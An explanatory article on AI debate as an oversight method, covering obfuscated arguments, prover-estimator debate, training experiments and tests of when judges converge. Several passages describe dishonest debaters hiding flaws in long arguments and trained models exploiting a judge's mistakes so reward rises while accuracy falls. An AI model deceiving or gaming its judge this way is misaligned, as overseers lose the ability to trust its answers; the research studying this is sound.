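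They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes but is too large to factor with known methods. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but suppose Alice claims that it has no factors. She picks a number *X* and divides her claim into two parts, that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. Bob knows that one part must be false, but he can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. If he guesses, Alice divides the part he chose in the same way, and as this repeats he almost certainly ends up disputing a range that contains no factor.

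Bob can defend his own answer by proving that the fast test works, but Alice can then make the same complaint about his proof, that some step must be wrong but she doesn't know which. The judge sees two long arguments, and each debater says the other's contains a hidden mistake. Almost any step the judge checks in either argument will be correct. If Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks one step at random will find the flaw in one debate out of 1,000.

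Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than following a proof. They worry more about ordinary questions, and they managed to build similar arguments for all the physics problems they were studying. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then argues that it supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has enough false subclaims to support almost anything.

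Long honest arguments look much the same as long dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find any flaw, or robust enough to fail only when many of its steps are wrong.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making a debater write out every step. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument that a person can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

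Barnes and Christiano's rules for human debates already used points as well as verdicts. A debater had to give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to pursue next, so that nobody could keep the debate going in circles without losing points. Stated probabilities also needed points, because a win-or-lose verdict rewards overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the number closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. Compared with the honest debater, the dishonest one then scores about 0.02 points more when the claim is true but about 5.3 fewer when it is false, which puts the honest debater ahead by 0.09 points on average.

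### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which first appeared in 2025, uses probabilities to relieve the honest debater of the search for the flaw. Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether his probability is too high, about right or too low.
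3. She splits the question into subclaims that together settle it.
4. Bob commits to probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of them is.
5. A program draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out the answer it implies, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. If Alice said "too low", she receives this number minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the reverse, and if she said "about right", nothing.
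6. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 5 with it, starting from the probability Bob gave it.
7. When a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it, and the person's verdict takes the place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

The payments grow from each stage to the next by a factor ρ, which measures how sensitive the argument is to mistakes. An argument is *ρ-stable* if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose Alice says that a drug works because most of three trials found a benefit, and all three really did. Two of them would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, which makes ρ equal to 1.5. The three payments then have weights of 4/9, 2/3 and 1.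 Alice's average totals depend on what Bob does:

| Bob's probabilities | First payment | Consistency check | Human check | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the drug and for each trial | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 30% for the drug, then 90% for each trial | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 30% for the drug, then 36% for each trial | 0.13 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

In the second row, Bob contradicts himself. If each trial has a 90% chance of having found a benefit, and the trials are independent, the chance that most of them did is 97%, not 30%. In the third row, he stays consistent, but Alice picks a trial and the person finds that it did show a benefit. Bob loses least by telling the truth from the start. Because the payments grow, Alice gains more when he is caught than she lost from his earlier answers. Discounting would do the opposite and give the human check the least weight.

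Suppose Alice's answer is wrong and she obfuscates by giving ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says so, and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, if a person judged it directly, calling Bob's estimate "too low" would gain her 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose her 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Under the older rules, where Bob had to name the false subclaim, he would have lost nine debates out of ten.

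This requires a stable argument, and many arguments are not stable. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to certainty that one of them is wrong. If a claim needs the support of a majority of 99 papers, ρ is 50 when only 50 support it and about 4 when 66 do. Bob can defeat a correct but unstable argument by slightly doubting every part of it. The protocol therefore rejects some correct answers, and the honest prover has to look for a more stable argument, which may not exist. Mathematical proofs are an obvious problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests leaving them to proof-checking software.

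Under the main theorem, if Alice is right, knows the answers to her subclaims and has a ρ-stable argument, she can average at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> against any Bob, however powerful, where *d* is the number of rounds before the human check. In the drug example, this is the 0.44 that she earned from an honest Bob. The theorem also shows that for every Alice, there is a Bob with moderately more computing power who limits her average to 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a margin as small as the designer likes. This limit doesn't require stability, so although Alice may lose with a correct but unstable argument, she can't on average use instability to win dishonestly.

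Together, the two parts imply that if stable arguments exist for nearly all questions, an Alice who plays almost optimally against a Bob who adapts to her answers nearly all of them correctly. The gap in payoffs is also large enough to learn from. With ten subclaims per round and four rounds, guessing where a flaw lies succeeds in one debate out of 10,000. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> debates for a useful signal, which is 256 for the same four rounds if ρ is 4.

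The theorem leaves several things open:

- It concerns averages, so it doesn't guarantee the right result in any particular debate.
- It shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training will find him. The proof builds Bob by correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which no developer has.
- Bob's size grows with 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, this factor is already over a billion.
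- It treats the person's verdict in the last step as correct.

The July 2026 version also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability using conditional probabilities. It does not include experiments with language models.

### What the training experiments reward

The most detailed training experiment so far uses no stage scores. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge, and the researchers kept it unchanged throughout. They compared three formats, labelled by who speaks:

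| Format | What the judge reads | When the reward comes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Alice's solution | After the solution |
| AB | The solution and Bob's criticism | After the criticism |
| ABA | The solution, the criticism and Alice's reply | After the reply, with the same reward for both of Alice's turns |

In another run, they rewarded Alice for matching the reference answer, which shows roughly how well she could do with a perfect judge.

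Although the reward comes only at the end of the debate, the method trains the model on one turn at a time. For each problem, the program picks a turn at random and generates the earlier turns once. It then generates several versions of the chosen turn, completes each debate, has the judge score it, and trains the model only on the chosen turn. If three criticisms of the same solution earn Bob 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the third was probably the best. A stage score would add little to this comparison because all three criticisms follow the same solution, so subtracting the judge's earlier opinion would lower their scores by the same amount.

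Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for a judge who is always right and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Unlike accuracy, it is low for a judge who accepts nearly everything, even if most solutions are correct. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts 63 of these and 10 of the 30 wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.58. If the judge later accepts 68 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones, Alice's average reward rises from 0.73 to 0.93, but the coefficient falls to 0.25.

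This is the pattern that appeared when Alice had no critic. Her reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient and her own accuracy fell, because she was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With Bob's criticism, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and her accuracy did not decline after its peak. On problems that the model had not trained on, the peaks were:

| Training | Peak accuracy |
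|---|---|
| A | 72.6% |
| AB | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the reference answers. The researchers put the probability that AB has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they admit that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also did only three training runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with reference answers. They consider the stability more important than the two extra points, and in practice they are probably right, because a developer without reference answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right time.

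Alice's reply helped only when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. With the standard judge, ABA had no advantage over AB in preliminary runs.

Because Alice's and Bob's rewards always add up to 1, the rewards can stay level while both debaters improve. The researchers therefore also matched each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Alice improved consistently for about the first 40% of training, and Bob for only about the first 25%. The debaters showed no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues worried about, in which honest debaters lose the ability to expose lies and lying becomes effective again.

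These results depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without the limit, Bob soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end this way unless the designer restricts the debaters. Allowing draws, or using a critic that didn't train alongside Alice, worked no better than having no critic. When Alice wrote her solution as short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

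Another test shows how much a final reward depends on the judge. The researchers trained only Bob, the critic, on solutions from a fixed model, and used the reference answers to set his reward in two ways. When they rewarded him for classifying solutions correctly himself, he learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Bob could often tell whether a solution was right but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change.

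Kenton and colleagues also discuss other experiments from 2026. Wells and colleagues used a similar set-up to train debaters on mathematics and found that Alice became more accurate while Bob increasingly exploited the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect the problems were too easy, because the model and the judge could solve most of them from the start. Gould and colleagues selected the best of several responses as a substitute for training. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic this way added little. Elasky and colleagues tested debate without training and found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

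## Testing a winner rule on human and AI judges

How long a debate should run depends on the judge, and theory can't predict how a particular judge will behave. A designer can test this by running debates on questions with known answers and asking for the judge's opinion at several points. Irving and colleagues proposed the simplest version of this test in 2018. They argued that further argument should no longer persuade the judge by the last statement. Debate isn't working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end.

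Passing this *convergence test* is necessary but not sufficient, so the designer has to measure accuracy as well as stability. A judge who always picks the first answer on the page passes because they never change their mind, and a more careful judge can still settle on the wrong answer.

### A procedure

1. Choose questions that have known answers but that the judge can't answer alone. Irving and colleagues suggest giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, so that knowing more stands in for thinking better.
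2. Assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. The honest debater should speak first in half of the debates.
3. Run each debate to its usual length, then give each debater one more turn that neither expected.
4. Record the judge's probability for the right answer after every turn, including the two extra ones.

The designer can then calculate five things:

- **Accuracy by prefix:** how often the judge favours the right answer after each turn.
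- **Flip rate:** how often a turn changes which answer the judge favours.
- **Final-turn flip rate:** how often the last regular turn does so.
- **Calibration:** whether the judge is right about 70% of the time when 70% confident, and so on.
- **Extension effect:** how much the two extra turns change accuracy.

Adding one turn to the debate would change its length and who speaks last, but adding two would keep the same last speaker.

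### Five invented debates

This table contains invented results for five four-turn debates, each with two extra turns. Each number is the probability, in percent, that the judge assigned to the right answer.

| Debate | First speaker | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Extra turn 5 | Extra turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Honest | 70 | 60 | 80 | 75 | 80 | 80 |
| B | Dishonest | 30 | 60 | 45 | 70 | 65 | 75 |
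| C | Honest | 75 | 40 | 65 | 35 | 60 | 40 |
| D | Dishonest | 40 | 55 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| E | Honest | 60 | 30 | 55 | 45 | 70 | 65 |

The *Brier score* in the next table is the average squared gap between the judge's probability for the right answer and 1. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score reflects both calibration and how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, so it helps to compare average confidence with accuracy too.

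| After turn | Verdicts right | Verdicts this turn flipped | Average confidence in the favoured answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 5 | | 67% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 4 | 61% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 4 of 5 | 3 | 63% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 3 of 5 | 3 | 69% | 0.18 |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 | 71% | 0.09 |
| 6 | 4 of 5 | 1 | 73% | 0.12 |

These debates fail the convergence test at their usual length. Three of the five verdicts flip at turn 4, each time in favour of the debater who has just spoken. The extra turns raise the number of correct verdicts from three to four, because the judge ends with the correct verdict in debate E. The verdict in debate C changes on every turn and may never settle.

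Stopping after turn 5 gives the most accurate results, but the honest debater speaks on that turn in debates A, C and E, including both debates where the turn flips the verdict. If the dishonest debater had spoken first in those debates, stopping there might have given very low accuracy.

Five debates are far too few for a test. Suppose that in 100 debates, the extra turns correct 12 wrong verdicts and overturn 4 right ones, so accuracy rises by 8 points. If the extra turns had no real effect, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time. If the split were 24 to 8 in 200 debates, that probability would be below 1%. These counts also give the two rates needed in the earlier formula for early stopping.

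### Asking without influencing the judge

The easiest way to collect the probabilities is to ask one judge after every turn, but a judge who has just said 70% may stay close to that number, which psychologists call *anchoring*. The judge would then switch between debaters too rarely, and the debate would seem to settle sooner than it does.

Repeated questions can also have the opposite effect. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's 1992 model of belief updating predicts that people who give an opinion after each piece of mixed evidence will weight the latest piece most heavily. It predicts that people who answer only once, after a short and simple series, will give the most weight to the first piece. Asking after every turn could therefore produce some of the swings the test is supposed to detect.

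AI judges can be sensitive to verdicts they see in their instructions. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models judged the same items independently, then again after seeing the other six models' opinions. They changed 276 verdicts on 323 items. Excluding six cases where the other models were evenly split, 96.3% of the changes went towards the majority. Some models changed less than 1% of their verdicts and one changed 26%. The ranking of models by how often they changed stayed almost the same when the researchers replaced the real opinions with random ones. These models saw other judges' verdicts, not their own, but the result is a good reason to hide all earlier verdicts from a judge.

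Each prefix of the transcript should have a separate judge, which is easy to arrange with AI because the designer can give each prefix to a fresh copy of the model. The copies are identical apart from what they have read, so a difference between their verdicts mostly reflects the extra turn. Repeating each judgment a few times shows how much of that difference is random variation.

Human judges vary more. If 70% of people choose the right answer after reading a given prefix, two people chosen at random will disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Comparing one person who stopped at turn 3 with another who stopped at turn 4 would then show an apparent flip in 42% of debates even if turn 4 had no effect. The designer needs several people per prefix and should compare their majority verdicts or average probabilities. With five people on each of six prefixes, 100 debates require 3,000 judgments.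 Testing only turns 2, 4 and 6 reduces this to 1,500.

Combining several people's votes also improves accuracy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, weighting votes by confidence raised human accuracy from 88% for single judges to between 95% and 98%. The designer should collect votes before the judges talk to each other. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of one model discuss a debate, copies in the minority changed their verdict 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. Minority copies with the right general belief gave up the correct answer more often than those with the wrong belief switched to it.

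Another group can judge every debate turn by turn. If their final verdicts match those of people who answered only once, the interim questions probably did little harm, and the designer can use this cheaper method from then on.

Even with separate judges, the first two turns of a six-turn debate may differ from a debate that both sides know will last two turns, because a debater who expects more time may save an argument for later. Before adopting a two-turn rule, the designer should also test it in debates where the debaters know about it. These tests should let debaters try to exploit the judge, for example by writing 16 versions of each statement and using the one that a model of the judge rates as most persuasive.

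### Studies that ask before and after

Irving and colleagues also suggested choosing a subject on which people are biased and comparing debates of one, two and three steps to see how the bias changes. Two later studies recruited people with mistaken beliefs, but every debate had three rounds, and participants gave verdicts only before and after it.

In Rahman and colleagues' 448 debate sessions about COVID-19 claims, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Among judges with mainstream views, 64.2% of first answers were right. By the end, 8.6% of all their answers had gone from right to wrong, and the reported totals imply that 15.5% had gone from wrong to right. These judges therefore corrected 43% of their wrong answers and abandoned 13% of their right ones, a ratio of 3.2. By the formula for early stopping, hearing the debate improves accuracy if this ratio exceeds 64.2/35.8, or about 1.8, so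 hearing it was clearly better than ruling without it.

The judges' confidence ratings were less useful than their verdicts. The judges had a Brier score of 0.231 (lower is better), compared with 0.335 when a single AI adviser argued for one side. If we read the ratings as probabilities, a judge who was right 70.1% of the time and always reported 70% confidence would have scored better, at 0.21. A rule that ended these debates once confidence reached a threshold would have relied on poor information.

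In 2026, Carro and colleagues collected 507 human decisions across five conditions. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft, and rated their confidence. In the main debate condition, they then read three short turns from each debater and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

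Participants started below the 50% accuracy that guessing would produce, partly because the researchers had recruited about half of them because they held mistaken beliefs. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 points. With roughly a hundred people per condition, an accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The result is decent evidence that debate loosened mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that it led people to the truth.

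Neither study can show when the judges changed their minds. Suppose two groups of judges both go from 41% accuracy before the debate to 58% after it, but the first reaches 58% after one round while the second stays at 41% until the last round. A one-round rule would work for the first group but leave the second at 41%. The studies also can't show whether a fourth round would have reversed the result.

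### Studies that compare lengths

In 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* measured judges' accuracy at several debate lengths. GPT-4-Turbo debaters argued for up to six rounds about stories that the judges could not see. The AI judges did best after one or two rounds. The GPT-4-Turbo judge stayed about as accurate in longer debates, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo judge became significantly less accurate after the second round. Both models are now old, so the exact turning point matters less than the difference between judges.

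The researchers still chose three rounds for their other experiments, so that a debater could criticise the opponent in the second round and defend itself in the third. They also wanted to prevent human judges from stopping too early. None of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. These opinions don't show that longer debates would have made the judges more accurate.

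Another result from the same experiments shows why a designer should record probabilities as well as verdicts. Since accuracy didn't improve with length, the researchers inferred that the dishonest debater became more persuasive in later rounds. But when GPT-4-Turbo rated individual arguments, its probability for the dishonest side fell from round to round. Accuracy can stay flat while that probability falls if later arguments mainly strengthen verdicts that were already right. For example, if a judge's probability for the correct answer rises from 70% to 90%, the average probability rises but no mistake is corrected.

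More argument hurt the weak judge in the earlier study, but Kenton and colleagues found the opposite pattern in training, where an extra turn helped the weakened judge most. This may be because their judge could check a reply against the mathematical solution in front of it, whereas the judges in the earlier study could not see the story and had to rely on the debaters' quotations from it.

Elasky and colleagues (2026) made the closest recent comparison of a prefix with a longer transcript. They tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. In three pairs, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that penalizes judges who accept nearly everything. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable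 difference.

For problems like these, judging the openings alone takes less work and seems just as good. A critic can show that a program is wrong by giving one input on which it fails, and the judge can verify this without hearing a reply. In the vacation debate, by contrast, the judge needed to hear the reply to the passport objection. Elasky and colleagues also left open whether rebuttals help during training, when critics could otherwise learn to make false objections that nobody has a chance to answer.

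Judges can score equally well on partial and complete transcripts even when rebuttals matter, because rebuttals can correct some verdicts and spoil an equal number of others. Only a comparison of individual verdicts would reveal this. A designer who could tell in advance which debates needed a reply would gain from allowing one in those debates.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* recorded human judges' probabilities after every round, but the judges also chose when to stop. Debates continued only when the judges were still unsure, so accuracy in round 4 is measured on harder questions than accuracy in round 1. To compare the rounds fairly, every debate has to run to the same length.

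Other recent measurements after each round come from cooperative debates without a separate judge, so they provide little evidence about when a judge has heard enough. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged feedback for one to five rounds. Their final accuracy peaked at 79.7% after one round, partly because one model got stuck in loops in longer exchanges. In *When Order Matters*, agreement among the three models levelled off by round 4, at about the same time as accuracy.

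### Judging speech by speech

An AI judge can also read a debate in stages without giving a verdict at each one. In *Debatrix*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) built a judge that analyses one speech at a time. It saves its notes on each speech and uses them to interpret the next. After the last speech, it combines the notes and names a winner.

The test used 22 debates from university championships, in which four teams compete and the opening two finish speaking before the closing two begin. The judge, which used ChatGPT, named a winning team in 51.5% of attempts. GPT-4 did so in 34.9% when it read each debate all at once. GPT-4 chose the team that spoke last in 56 of 66 attempts, though that team had won only 6 of the 22 debates.

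These scores are less impressive when compared with simple alternatives. In 16 of the debates, two teams had won, and Liang and colleagues accepted either as correct. Picking a team at random would therefore have been right about 43% of the time, and always naming the second team to speak would have been right in 16 of the 22 debates, or 73%. A version that read the debate speech by speech but considered all aspects together scored 30.3%. The improvement came from combining speech-by-speech reading with separate analyses of arguments, sources, language and how well the teams answered each other.

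*Debatrix* therefore applies the transcript rule. It can score individual speeches, but those scores rate quality, and a team can give the best speech and still be behind. To adapt the system for the convergence test, a designer could give the notes so far to a fresh copy of the model and ask which team is winning. But the notes contain the judge's earlier assessments, which could anchor later verdicts, so a control group of copies would have to read the original speeches instead. The right answer here is also the decision of a human panel, so the experiment measures how well a model predicts human judges, not how well it finds the truth.

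### From human judges to AI judges

Human judges are expensive, so designers would like to choose a rule with a small group of them and then apply it with an AI judge, or the reverse. Comparisons of human and AI judges give little support for either shortcut. In one comparison, where the judges couldn't see the story, people reached 88% accuracy and the best AI judge 76%. In Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims, people reached 70.1% and an ordinary AI judge 69.8%, but AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

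Carro and colleagues' AI judges were usually more accurate than their human judges, but most gained less from the debate. The researchers tested each model with no assigned belief and with instructions to hold either a right or a wrong general belief about the topic:

| Judge | No assigned belief, before → after | Assigned belief, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
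| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |

Only three of these changes are statistically significant: GPT-5.2's gain without an assigned belief, and the gains of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with an assigned belief. A much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% without an assigned belief. The larger models probably knew many of the answers already, so debate could not help them much.

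Assigning beliefs makes the models' starting accuracy more like that of the human judges, but it doesn't make them change their minds in the same way. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with the right belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for copies with the wrong one. The debate mostly strengthened the belief a model started with. Carro and colleagues point out that they told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them good reasons. Some models may have followed the first instruction more closely than the second.

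Confidence doesn't transfer reliably either. In the 2024 experiments with hidden stories, people were underconfident and the AI judge was overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the researchers swapped the positions of the two answers, yet remained more than 98% confident. Carro and colleagues' human judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or higher. They were more accurate when more confident, but a rule that treated a rating of 85 as an 85% chance of being right would have stopped debates too soon.

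In a fair comparison, people and models judge the same transcripts, cut at the same points. Irving and colleagues suggest something similar for checking a model that predicts human verdicts. Agreement after the last turn is not enough, because an AI judge could match people there but be much easier to mislead after turn 2, so a cut that was safe with people would fail with the model. The designer should also repeat the test after the debaters have trained against the AI judge, in case they have learned to exploit it.
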